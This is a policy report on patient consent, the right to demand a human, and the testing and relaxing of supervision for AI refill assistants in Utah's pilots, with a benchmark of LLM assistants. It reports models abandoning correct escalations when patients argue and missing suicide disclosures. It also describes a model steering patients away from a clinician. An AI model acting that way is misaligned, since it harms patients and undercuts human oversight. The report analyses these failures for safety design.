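Pressing a consent button is poor evidence that a patient understands what they are agreeing to. In an experiment published in 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and 98% missed clauses in its terms, including one that required them to give up their first-born child. Clinicians check understanding by asking patients to explain the plan in their own words, and a chatbot can check it by asking a question or two.

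Capacity to consent means being able to understand the facts, see how they apply to oneself, weigh the options and state a choice, four abilities that Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out in 1988. Doctronic's drug list includes donepezil and memantine, which treat Alzheimer's disease. Some people taking them can still decide about a refill, but a request for either drug should lead the assistant to ask who is typing and whether someone else has legal authority to decide. Doctronic's selfie and photo ID confirm whose account it is, but not who is typing or who has that authority.

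### Opt-in, opt-out and notice alone

| Approach | If the patient does nothing | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice alone | The AI goes ahead | Tools that help a clinician who still makes the decision | Someone who objects has no way to refuse |
| Opt-out | The AI goes ahead | Low-risk steps that a patient can easily skip | Silence counts as agreement, even from people who never saw the notice |
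| Opt-in | The AI stays out | Assistants that advise, triage or act on a treatment | People who ignore the question miss any benefit |

The default matters because many people accept whatever is already set. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein showed this in 2003 by asking 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. When they had to choose with no default, 79% agreed.

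Opt-in can understate how many people are willing to use the AI, while opt-out can count people as willing when they never made a choice. An assistant can avoid both problems by showing two equally prominent buttons, one for the AI and one for a clinician, with neither selected. This is still opt-in, since the AI does nothing until the patient chooses it.

### When AI needs its own consent

Some lawyers think most medical AI is like a calculator or a textbook, which doctors use without asking the patient's permission. Glenn Cohen concluded in a 2020 article in the *Georgetown Law Journal* that American consent law would seldom require doctors to mention an AI that had helped them reach a decision. Utah's malpractice statute is also narrow, because a patient who sues over missing information must show that the care carried a substantial risk of serious harm and that a reasonable person who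 knew of that risk would have refused the care.

That reasoning applies less well to an AI that replaces the clinician. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a patient could sue for battery if he had agreed to one surgeon and another operated. Battery requires physical contact, so the ruling would not extend to a chatbot, but the court recognised that patients care about both who treats them and what treatment they get.

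Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a middle position in *JAMA* in 2025. In their view, what a hospital owes patients depends on how likely the tool is to cause physical harm and whether patients can act on the information. If a hospital runs a sepsis alarm on every ward, asking each patient for consent would be pointless, because the hospital could not realistically exclude anyone. A refill assistant meets both conditions for consent, because a wrong renewal can injure someone and a clinician could handle the request instead.

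Others think patients have a right to refuse AI even when the risk is small. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defended this right in 2020, partly because a patient may reasonably worry about what these systems will do to health care in the long run. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Dullabh, Zott and colleagues also argue that patients should be able to opt out of generative AI in their care. The main objection is cost. If a third of patients refuse, the clinic has to keep enough staff for them, and everyone else may wait longer or pay more.

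That objection is strong for an AI that only drafts a clinician's notes, and notifying patients is usually enough there. It is much weaker for an assistant that questions patients and acts on their answers, because the service needs clinicians for handovers anyway.

The 2025 Illinois law on AI in therapy requires a client's written consent before a therapist uses AI to support a recorded session. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent. This definition of consent would also suit a refill service, although the law does not cover one.

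A patient's consent cannot make an unsafe assistant acceptable, because she cannot judge whether it misses too many cases of bleeding.

### What patients say they want

Most Americans want to know when AI is involved in their care. In a survey of 2,021 adults reported by Jodyn Platt and colleagues in 2024, about 63% fully agreed that it was important to be notified, and only about 5% disagreed. However, wanting to be notified is a weaker demand than wanting the right to refuse the use of AI.

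People are more divided about accepting AI care. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations, and 79% would not want a chatbot for mental health support. In a 2023 study by Christopher Robertson and colleagues, 47% of 2,472 people chose an AI clinic over a human doctor. Assuming agreement would therefore go against the wishes of roughly half the patients.

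How much patients are told also affects whether they consent. Katharine Lawrence and colleagues asked 103 patients in New York about software that listens to a visit and writes the doctor's notes. With a basic explanation, 81.6% said they would consent. When they heard more about the AI's features, where the data went and which companies were involved, 55.3% said they would. A company that reports a high opt-in rate should therefore publish the explanation it gave patients.

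None of these surveys asked about an AI renewing a prescription, and the Pew answers date from before most people had used a chatbot.

### Consent in the Utah pilots

Patients must acknowledge the notice, and Doctronic's contract also states that they "will consent to participate". The contract does not specify what they agree to or how Doctronic must ask, so a company could plausibly treat the acknowledgement as the consent.

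Legion Health says in its launch post on Y Combinator's *Legion Health* page that patients explicitly opt in, learn that they are dealing with AI, verify their identity and then complete a safety review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the same sequence on its own page but does not mention the opt-in.

How freely a patient consents depends on what happens if they refuse. In Utah, a new patient may wait weeks or months for an ordinary appointment, and about 22% of adults have no primary-care provider, according to figures cited by the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office also estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. A woman with two venlafaxine tablets left and no appointment until next month can refuse the AI in theory, but if she does, she may start having withdrawal symptoms within days.

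One reply is that the AI gives her an extra option without removing any. The company did not cause the shortage, and banning the service would leave her worse off. This is a good reason to regard her agreement as valid, but not to conclude that she is comfortable with AI, since she might have chosen a clinician if one had been available.

The reply also fails if the company controls the alternative. Legion runs both the AI and a psychiatry clinic, and its launch page presents cutting the cost of clinicians' labour as a central aim. Legion could make patients wait longer or pay more to see a clinician without refusing anyone. Regulators should therefore compare waiting times and prices for the AI and for clinicians.

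Published prices already differ. Legion's pilot costs $19 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, and Gizmodo's *Utah Is Giving Dr. AI the Power to Renew Drug Prescriptions* describes the fee as a subscription, so someone who renews every 90 days would pay $57 per renewal. Doctronic charges $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, while a video visit with one of its physicians costs $39, so a Doctronic patient who prefers a human could pay almost ten times as much.

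Two arrangements reduce that pressure. Axios reports that patients can get a free video consultation if the bot finds their prescription ineligible, and the state promises free access to a physician for patients in any active pilot. Someone who declines the AI on the first screen may not count as being in the pilot, though. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug they have on file, without the prescriber's approval. The refill can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Mentioning these refills on the consent screen would make it easier to refuse the AI.

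### The Boston study and its volunteers

The AMIE clinic study in Boston used a much more formal consent process because it was research and needed an ethics committee's approval. Patients received an information sheet through the clinic's website. The sheet explained the risks and stated that their decision would not affect their care. Researchers then phoned them, and those who agreed signed an electronic form. Patients lost nothing by refusing, because they all already had an appointment.

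Brodeur and colleagues offered each patient $25 for the AMIE conversation and another $25 for an optional interview, and raised the payments to $50 midway through because recruitment was slow. Paying volunteers for their time is normal, and two randomised trials that Scott Halpern and colleagues reported in 2021 found no sign that payment made people ignore research risks. Payment can still change who takes part, and because patients were paid, the study probably cannot show how many would choose AMIE without payment.

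Of the 140 people who agreed by phone, 20 never completed the form and six did not turn up for the conversation. Some may have forgotten, but the gap between the call and the form also gave them time to change their minds. Patients don't have that time when a refill app asks for consent and starts at once.

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study, so the 140 consents were just under 10% of visits. Many of the other patients were ineligible, so this figure does not show how many refused. Participants needed English as their primary language and a device larger than a phone. Just over half of participants were under 50, whereas people over 60 made over half of the clinic's urgent-care visits.

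Such differences matter if the AI works less well for people who don't opt in. Suppose it misses a warning sign in 1% of volunteers but in 4% of other patients. A trial with volunteers would show a miss rate of 1%. If volunteers make up a tenth of all patients, the miss rate after launch to everyone would be 3.7% (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 4%).

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. People without a regular doctor have more reason to use Doctronic, and their renewals may be riskier than average. Utah's AI office acknowledges that it does not know how self-selection affects the pilot's results. A 2009 review by Michelle Kho and colleagues found that patients who let researchers use their medical records differed from those who refused, but in no consistent direction.

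Utah's office has recommended that Doctronic record why patients decline both a search for their medical records and a free telehealth visit, for example because they value their privacy or have no previous doctor. As a partial remedy, an assistant could ask the same optional question of people who decline the AI. If most of them are over 70 or speak Spanish at home, the company knows which patients its results do not cover.

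### Hard cases

Someone in crisis should not have to get past a consent screen to reach help. Emergency numbers should appear before it, and the software should check anything the patient types for signs of danger, even if she hasn't consented. The law makes a similar exception for doctors, who may treat an unconscious patient without consent. The exception is narrow, so it would justify connecting her to a human but not continuing the refill interview. Suicidal thoughts alone don't remove a person's capacity to make decisions, so a clinician should still ask what she wants.

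A minor usually needs a parent's consent, but a teenager may be asking about something she has not told her parents. Nolla Health avoids the problem by excluding everyone under 18. Doctronic's contract sets no minimum age, but its drug list includes contraceptives and asthma inhalers, which many teenagers use. States differ on which treatments a minor can consent to alone, so the safest rule is to send anyone under 18 to a clinician who knows the local law.

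In a 2003 national survey, about 36% of American adults had basic or lower health literacy, so a consent text should use short sentences and come with a recording. It should also be available in every language the assistant uses. A model that translated the text itself could change the meaning, so a qualified translator should check a fixed version in each language in advance. The assistant should hand over anyone who cannot follow the text to a clinician with an interpreter.

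Consent can also go out of date when the amount of human review changes. Doctronic's physicians check every prescription renewal in the pilot's first phase but only a random sample in the third, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The contract sets that sample at 5% to 10%. A patient who agreed because a doctor would check each renewal has not agreed to the third phase.

Dullabh and colleagues suggest that systems that change over time may need dynamic consent, in which patients review their choices as circumstances change. Asking for consent again after every software update would teach people to press "yes" without reading. A service should ask again when it changes who checks the decision, what the AI may do, where the data goes or what the patient pays, or when it discovers a serious new risk. A notice is enough for smaller changes.

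A patient may also withdraw consent halfway through. The AI should then stop asking questions and pass the unfinished request to a clinician, along with the answers already given if the patient agrees. Withdrawal must not cancel a hard stop, so someone still has to call a patient who mentions an overdose and then presses "Stop using the AI".

### A model consent step

After the opening message, Larkfield's patients could see this screen:

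> **Who should handle your refill?** If you choose **our AI**, it will ask about your health and decide whether to renew your medicine. No doctor checks the decision before it goes to your pharmacy. The AI can't examine you or see your full medical record, and it could miss a side effect or a dangerous mix of medicines. A refill here doesn't replace a check-up. If you choose **a clinician**, you'll pay the same price and should hear from us by 6 pm tomorrow. If you may run out before then, tell us now, or ask your pharmacist about an emergency refill. Choosing a clinician won't affect your care, and you can switch at any time.

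The buttons for the two choices need to be the same size and colour, and the screen should show the AI's latest measured error rate once the company has a reliable one.

A patient who chooses the AI then answers two questions: "Who decides whether to renew your medicine?" and "What can you do if you change your mind?" If she gets one wrong, the assistant explains the point and asks again in different words. After a second wrong answer, a clinician takes the request. This handover should not count as a refusal, because she may need the medicine urgently.

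A separate screen shows the question, "May we use your conversation to improve our AI?" The patient's refill goes ahead whatever she answers, and if she doesn't answer, that counts as a no. Giving a different company access to her records, or using her data in a new way, requires a separate question.

The software should store the exact text the patient saw, its language and version, the time, her choices and her answers to the two questions. It should also record which model was in use, how clinicians were checking its decisions at the time, and whether a guardian agreed on her behalf. A court or an auditor could not tell from a bare tick in a database what she had agreed to.

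She can withdraw by pressing "Stop using the AI", which stays on every screen, or by saying so in her own words. European data law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and the same rule makes sense here. She should not have to phone an office or explain herself, and any AI subscription should end the same day. The confirmation should state what has happened to her refill, which answers remain in her medical record, and who will contact her next.

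## Letting patients demand a human at any point

Patients who ask for a human can want different things, some of which take much more of a clinician's time than others, so the service has to work out what each patient is asking for. A patient who presses "Stop using the AI" has withdrawn her consent, while one who types "can I talk to someone?" may only want a single answer before she carries on with the AI.

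### Three kinds of demand

Some patients want to speak to a human instead of the AI. For example, a woman renewing an antidepressant after a miscarriage may not want to type about the miscarriage to a program. If she asks for a clinician, the clinician has to hold the whole conversation, which might take ten minutes, but can ask about things the AI's questions leave out and may hear that she is crying.

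Other patients don't mind the AI's questions but want a human to check its decision before it takes effect. The clinician reads the transcript and approves or changes the decision, perhaps in three minutes. This can stop a wrong renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, but the patient has to wait, and the clinician sees only what the AI asked about. The Utah Department of Commerce says every patient in the first phase of Doctronic's pilot gets this check without asking.

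A patient may also contest a decision the AI has already made. Suppose it refuses to renew a man's blood-pressure tablets because it misread the date of his last blood test. If he contests this, a clinician has to reopen the case, find the mistake and perhaps ring the pharmacy, which might take fifteen minutes. Contesting works well against wrong refusals, since the man knows he has no tablets and has a reason to complain, but badly against wrong approvals, because he may notice nothing until the drug harms him.

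If a request is unclear, the assistant should assume the patient wants to speak to a person. The clinician who takes the call can also check or reverse the decision.

### Utah's promises and the signed agreements

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that a patient in a clinical pilot can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. Companies must treat such a handover as the tool working correctly, and the office says it writes the agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less".

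Doctronic's signed agreement largely supports the first promise. Patients can request a physician's review "at any point in the renewal process", and the company must show the option throughout the interface and provide it "without barriers". The agreement doesn't say whether patients must give a reason, but requiring one would be a barrier. The right to a review may not cover someone whose renewal the AI refused last week, because the renewal process is arguably over. The agreement also sets no deadline for the physician's answer.

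The claim that companies gain nothing is harder to accept. Each request takes up physician time at Doctronic, and one of the company's benchmarks is the share of eligible renewals that the AI approves. The rate at which patients ask for a human becomes a benchmark only in the second phase, and it has no target. Leaving out a target is sensible, since a low rate could mean either that patients are content or that they cannot find the button.

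The state's summary of the Legion Health agreement lists a simple request for human review among the hard stops, along with suicidal thinking and mania. TechRepublic, which describes the signed agreement, confirms that patients can ask at any point. The only time limit it reports is 24 business hours for urgent reviews.

The promise of a free telehealth consultation at any hour has weaker support. The office extends it to patients "in any active pilot", but it appears in a part of the FAQ described there as applying to Nolla Health and Expect Fitness. The safety plan in Doctronic's agreement contains no such promise, and the only price it lists for seeing a physician is $39, for a video visit. TechRepublic's account of Legion's agreement doesn't mention a free consultation either. The office may have arranged one with each company separately, but the safety plan would give a Doctronic patient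 little basis for disputing a $39 charge.

She is not a party to the agreement, so she probably could not enforce it in court. Her practical remedy is to complain to the office, which can demand a plan from the company and end the agreement.

Utah patients outside the pilots have no comparable promise. McDermott Will & Emery's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* explains that the state's general AI law requires disclosure but does not require consent or directly regulate how a professional uses the AI afterwards.

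### The law elsewhere

Patients in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no general legal right to demand a human whenever an AI clinical assistant questions or advises them. Most of the rights that do exist apply after software has made a decision.

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company that relies on the person's explicit consent, or on a contract with them, must let them obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

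Refusing someone's epilepsy tablets would probably count as a significant effect, because European regulators' guidelines mention decisions about access to health services, but telling someone to rest a sore throat probably would not. Article 22 also stops applying if a doctor reviews each decision, has the authority and competence to change it, and really considers the case.

Companies cannot always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving the last step to a person. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might cover a triage score that a clinic's receptionists always follow.

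The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that a person can understand the output, override it and stop the system. The article does not let patients summon that person, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed the suppliers' duty. Article 86 lets people obtain an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions, but does not entitle them to a new decision. It covers emergency triage systems, for example, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

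European bank customers are better placed than patients to demand a human. Under EU rules that took effect in June 2026, someone buying a financial service online can ask for a human instead of a chatbot before signing the contract.

The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, effective February 2026. Companies may now let software make many significant decisions alone if people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. Parliament kept tighter limits for health data, so a clinical assistant that decides alone will usually still need the patient's explicit consent.

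Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have let people appeal harmful decisions to a human. The state postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law, which covers health care among other fields, lets people ask for human review after an adverse decision, but only as far as the review is commercially reasonable.

| Rule | Speak to a human instead | Check before the decision takes effect | Contest the decision afterwards |
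|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's refill pilots | Yes | Yes | Unclear once the renewal process has ended |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | Yes, if software alone made a significant decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | No; suppliers must only make oversight possible | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | Explanation only |
| UK rules since February 2026 | No | No | Yes, on similar conditions to the GDPR |
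| Colorado, from January 2027 | No | No | Yes, where commercially reasonable |

California's AB 3030 makes clinics explain how to contact a human, but does not say how soon anyone must answer.

### Should patients have such a right?

In 2020, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defended a right to refuse medical AI. They argued that, as well as making decisions, doctors help patients work out what they want, for example whether a steadier mood is worth losing their sex drive. They also argued that AI can be biased in ways that neither the patient nor the doctor can see.

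In another article that year, they argued that a patient can contest a diagnosis only if she can find out what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the AI and the clinicians divided the work. On that view, a refill service that replies "not eligible" and offers an appeal gives her very little information to base the appeal on.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that people should have a general right to a human decision. His 2020 article in the *Virginia Law Review* concerned government decisions, such as those about bail and welfare. He found that the right could not be justified in general by accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need to treat each case individually, or harm to others. Human officials also make mistakes and hide their reasons. He preferred a right to a "well-calibrated machine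 decision", which people could enforce in court. Applied to refills, his argument suggests funding a better detector before more reviewers.

But calibration describes groups of patients. An assistant may be right for 98 of every 100 people like her, but she may know something relevant that it never asked about, such as that she fainted on Tuesday. She also cannot check its calibration when she is at home with two tablets left. Medicine also differs from bail because patients can normally turn down a particular clinician, so a service without a human option would leave them with less choice than they have now.

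A refill service can justify offering a human on request if some patients who ask know something the AI does not, and answering them costs a reasonable amount. The service doesn't need to believe that a human decision is always better, which Huq gives reason to doubt.

### Slower, less accurate or only a formality

Human review can make decisions worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that humans working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's diagnoses made them worse more often than better. Doctronic's reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other, so a reviewer who reverses a decision has not necessarily corrected it.

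Whether review on request helps depends on which patients ask. Suppose an assistant decides 1,000 renewals and gets 20 wrong, and 50 patients ask for a human. If patients with wrong decisions are no more likely to ask than others, only about one of the 50 has a wrong decision. Reviewers might correct it but wrongly change two correct decisions, which leaves 21 errors. If patients can often tell that something is wrong, eight of the 50 might have wrong decisions. If reviewers correct six of those and wrongly change two correct decisions, 16 errors remain.

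Hospital experience suggests that such doubts can be informative. Under Martha's Rule in England, patients and families who fear that someone is deteriorating can call for an urgent review by a different team. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis at 13 after doctors failed to act on her parents' concerns. NHS England reported about 4,900 calls between September 2024 and June 2025, and 241 of them led to potentially life-saving treatment. Hospital patients are much sicker than people renewing prescriptions, staff made some of the calls, and nobody knows how many patients would have received the treatment anyway. Still, about one call in twenty led to such treatment, which is a high rate when anyone can call.

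A review can also be a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Even a conscientious reviewer may defer to the AI, a tendency called automation bias. Clinicians affected by it often fail to detect or correct AI errors, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*.

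In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists given wrong suggestions rated only 20% correctly. A reviewer should therefore read the patient's answers and record a decision before seeing the AI's.

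The wait for a clinician is a drawback, and the patient should be free to decide whether to accept it. Unless her case has triggered a hard stop, she can ask for a clinician, see that the wait is three hours, and go back to the AI. A request for a human should never delay an instruction to call an ambulance.

Review on request also becomes more valuable as routine supervision shrinks. Public Citizen warns that human review in several such pilots will become "episodic rather than continuous". Once Doctronic's physicians stop checking every renewal in advance, most patients whose renewals the AI approves will have a physician look first only if they ask.

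### Recognising and answering a request

Patients who want a human are more likely to write "is anyone there?", "this isn't helping", "I'd rather not tell a computer" or "AGENT" than "I request human review". If the request is plain, the assistant should stop its questions and open a case at once. After a vaguer message, it can ask once, "Would you like to speak to a clinician?", with buttons for yes and no. A needless question takes only a few seconds to answer, so the assistant can ask it after even a very weak hint. It should do so in every language it supports.

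A permanent "Talk to a person" button helps patients who don't know what to type. It should be in the same place on every screen, including the identity check, the refusal message and the confirmation that a renewal has gone through. The identity check is easy to forget, but some patients who have the right tablets will fail it because their photograph is badly lit.

Pressing the button must not start an argument. In 2023 the American Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described bank customers stuck in "doom loops" with chatbots that repeated unhelpful answers and gave no way to reach a person. A language model may produce something similar out of helpfulness, for instance "I can probably sort this out faster." Program code should therefore send a fixed reply. At Larkfield, it could read:

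> I've stopped the refill questions and asked a clinician to join you. Most people wait less than 25 minutes. There's no charge. You don't have to tell me why. If this could be an emergency, call 911 now. You can close the app, and we'll text you when the clinician is ready.

The assistant should base the waiting time it gives patients on the actual queue. If nine in ten recent patients waited less than 25 minutes, it should give that figure rather than the average, which might be eight minutes. If no clinician is on duty until morning, the assistant has to tell the patient.

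The company can cover free reviews by spreading their cost over all its patients. Suppose 36 of every 1,000 patients ask for a human, each conversation takes ten minutes, and a clinician costs $120 an hour. The conversations would cost $720, or 72 cents per renewal. If only the 36 patients paid, each would owe $20, and those with the least money would stop asking for a human.

Companies that charge low fees are more tempted to hide the button for reaching a human. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's acne service starts at $4.99 a month. At $120 an hour for a clinician's time, one ten-minute call would cost $20, or about four months of fees at that price.

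The person who answers must be able to change the outcome. A call-centre worker who can only read the AI's decision aloud does not meet a patient's demand for a human. Larkfield's reviewer needs:

- a licence to prescribe where the patient is
- the full transcript and pharmacy records
- freedom to contact the patient and ask new questions
- power to approve, change or stop the renewal without a manager's permission

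If a clinician has already approved the decision the patient contests, a different clinician should review it. The company should not pay reviewers by the number of cases they close or judge them by how often they agree with the AI. The patient should get the result in writing, with the reason.

### A staffing example

Companies adopt these assistants partly because clinicians are scarce, so letting patients ask for a clinician at any point could seem to defeat the purpose. How serious this problem is depends on how many patients ask, and Utah's published results for Doctronic do not include that rate.

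Suppose a service receives 1,000 renewal requests a day and its AI hands over 28% of them, the share TechTarget reports for Doctronic's first five months. Some of the other 720 patients also ask for a human. Each case takes ten minutes, and a clinician spends 6.4 hours of an eight-hour shift on cases, leaving some slack for busy periods.

| Patients asking for a human, of the other 720 | Cases for clinicians | Hours of work | Shifts per day |
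|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 46.7 | 7.3 |
| 5% (36 patients) | 316 | 52.7 | 8.2 |
| 20% (144 patients) | 424 | 70.7 | 11.0 |
| 50% (360 patients) | 640 | 106.7 | 16.7 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 166.7 | 26.0 |

At a request rate of 5%, patients add six hours a day to a workload of about 47. If 31% of the AI's handovers are overly cautious, as at Doctronic, those take 14.5 hours a day. A company short of clinicians would gain more from carefully refining its handover triggers than from discouraging patients from asking for a human.

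Half of patients might ask for a human, since roughly half the people in the Robertson survey preferred a human doctor. Even then, the service would need about a third fewer clinicians than one that gave every patient a ten-minute conversation. But that comparison overstates the AI's savings, because doctors often renew a prescription without speaking to the patient. If that takes three minutes, 1,000 renewals need only 50 hours. Compared with that, the AI in this example would save almost no clinician time unless few patients asked for a human and many of those who did only wanted a check.

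Small services get too few requests to keep clinicians busy around the clock. With 100 renewals a day and a 5% request rate, clinicians have just over five hours of work, but covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time clinicians. Such a service should share an on-call clinician with others, or offer immediate conversations only at stated hours and promise a call the next morning for anything that isn't urgent.

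Some patients will ask for a human more often than others. A 2005 review by Peter Vedsted and Morten Christensen found that the tenth of patients who contacted their general practice most often accounted for 30% to 50% of contacts. A daily limit on requests would be dangerous, because an anxious patient's ninth call may be about a real heart attack. It is better to give such patients one named clinician who knows their case and can arrange a proper appointment. The software can add repeated messages about the same problem to one open case, as long as it still checks each message for new warning signs.

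### Products with no clinicians

A consumer chatbot with no medical staff cannot offer human review, and it should say so when someone asks for it. It could truthfully answer, "I can't connect you to a clinician, and no clinician is reading this chat. A pharmacist or your own doctor's office can help, and I can write a summary for you to show them." The chatbot can then find the number of a nurse line or an out-of-hours service near the user, and put the user's own words at the top of the summary.

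The chatbot should not write "I'll pass this on", show a spinning "connecting" symbol, or introduce a second AI persona as a specialist. If the company has human customer support, the chatbot can offer it for billing problems, but must explain that the staff cannot give medical advice. A company that sells access to doctors through a partner should state the price and the wait before the user shares more symptoms, and list free services beside the paid one.

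## Testing the safeguards and deciding when to relax supervision

A written trigger or a "Talk to a person" button protects patients only if it works in real conversations. The company should first test both on invented patients, so that mistakes harm no one. It should then test them with real patients under close supervision, and relax that supervision only as the evidence improves.

### The order of testing

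Testing starts with written cases. For every trigger, clinicians describe some patients who should set it off and similar patients who should not, and record the right outcome before anyone runs the software. For the pregnancy trigger, one patient might write "I'm nine weeks along" and another "my sister is pregnant". Without the cases that should not set off a trigger, an assistant that handed over every patient would get a perfect score.

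Testers then alter each case, one detail at a time. They misspell the message, reword it, add normal blood results, or add a husband who says his wife is just tired. A hard stop has to fire in every version. Because a language model's answers vary, testers should run each version several times. The antidepressant list has 14 triggers. With 20 patients per trigger, five versions of each patient and three runs of each version, that makes 4,200 tests, which software can run overnight.

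The next step is to simulate conversations in which a second program plays the patient and mentions some symptoms only if the assistant asks about them. This tests the assistant's questions as well as its decisions.

In silent running, the assistant handles real requests, but its decisions have no effect and clinicians decide every case without seeing them. This gives the first realistic estimate of how often each trigger fires. Patients should answer the assistant's own questions before a clinician interviews them from scratch, because testers can't learn what the assistant would have asked if it only reads a nurse's conversation. The only exception to the silence is that the software must alert someone if the assistant detects that a patient is suicidal.

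In supervised use, a clinician approves each of the assistant's decisions before it takes effect. Later, clinicians review each decision after it takes effect, and eventually they review only a sample. Utah's published review stages begin with supervised use.

### PatientAgentBench

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on simulated conversations. The team works at Amazon, whose One Medical business offers patients an AI assistant. They used a language model to generate 1,200 patients, each with a medical record, a current problem and one of six personalities, such as anxious, terse or sceptical.

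One model plays the patient, and the model under test plays the assistant. The assistant can see the medical record but has to ask why the patient has come. It has 15 tools, including ones for booking appointments, requesting refills and queuing the patient for a video call. A conversation can last up to 15 turns.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 act as a jury, reading each conversation, checking what the tools actually did, and scoring the assistant from 1 to 5 on six scales. Two of the scales, clinical safety and triage, cover escalation. An assistant automatically scores 1 on clinical safety if it misses emergency symptoms or offers no crisis resources in a mental health emergency. Its triage score depends on whether it asked enough questions before acting and chose the right level of care. An average of 3 is a pass.

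| Model | Passed on clinical safety | Passed on triage | Overall score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 88% | 4.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 76% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 86% | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 82% | 4.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 60% | 3.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 36% | 3.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 47% | 3.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% | 46% | 3.45 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 32% | 3.40 |
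| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 32% | 3.10 |

Even weak models usually escalated obvious emergencies, but the weakest missed most disclosures of suicidal thoughts. Triage was worst when a patient with several illnesses asked for something routine, such as a change of pharmacy, and the assistant did it without asking about her health. Refill services could have the same problem, because a refill is also a routine request.

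Sceptical, stoic and terse patients received the worst triage, and some of the weakest models abandoned a correct escalation when the patient objected. Test cases should therefore include patients who give short answers and patients who argue.

The most common safety failure was leaving out the 988 crisis line, which ordinary code could add every time. When the team wrote clinical screening steps into the assistant's instructions, its overall score rose by 0.21 points and it passed nearly 99% of conversations on every scale. So safety depends on the whole assistant as well as the model behind it. But the team used the benchmark's results to write those steps, so the gain might be smaller on new cases.

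A conversation can score well overall and still be dangerous. Clinical safety accounts for 2.0 of the 8.3 units of weight, so a conversation that scores 1 for safety and 5 for everything else still averages about 4.0. Vatanparvar and colleagues themselves warn that the total is "not a safety gate". Averaging the jurors' scores creates a similar problem, because a conversation passes if one juror gives it 1 for a missed emergency and the other gives it 5.

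The two jurors are also the two highest-scoring models, and a model may favour answers in its own style. As a check, clinicians scored 75 of the conversations. The jury's scores were within one point of theirs 79% of the time on safety and 84% on triage, although one point can separate a pass from a fail. The jury was usually stricter than the clinicians. The simulation has no real clinician answering the video queue, so it cannot test whether anyone takes over the case.

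### Utah's review stages

Each Utah pilot moves from reviewing prescriptions before they go out to reviewing them afterwards, and then to reviewing only a sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a company that misses a benchmark does not advance, but the benchmarks differ considerably between pilots.

| Company | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards | Long-term sampling |
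|---|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | A random sample each month |
| Doctronic | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group; the agreement sets no pass mark | Next 1,000 patients; no pass mark | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |
| Nolla Health | Every prescription, by two physicians, with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases | Weekly review | At least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

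Nolla's percentage is lower than Legion's, but its gate is stricter on hard stops, because missing even one blocks the move to lighter review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of Legion's agreement lists no separate limit on missed hard stops.

Doctronic's original agreement required advance review for the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. If 2% of renewals were for blood thinners, physicians would have checked about five of those before the AI could renew them alone. Under the revised rule, physicians check 250 blood thinner renewals, which would take about 12,500 requests at that rate. Less common drugs could therefore stay under full review for a long time, which is sensible because physicians have seen the AI handle so few of them.

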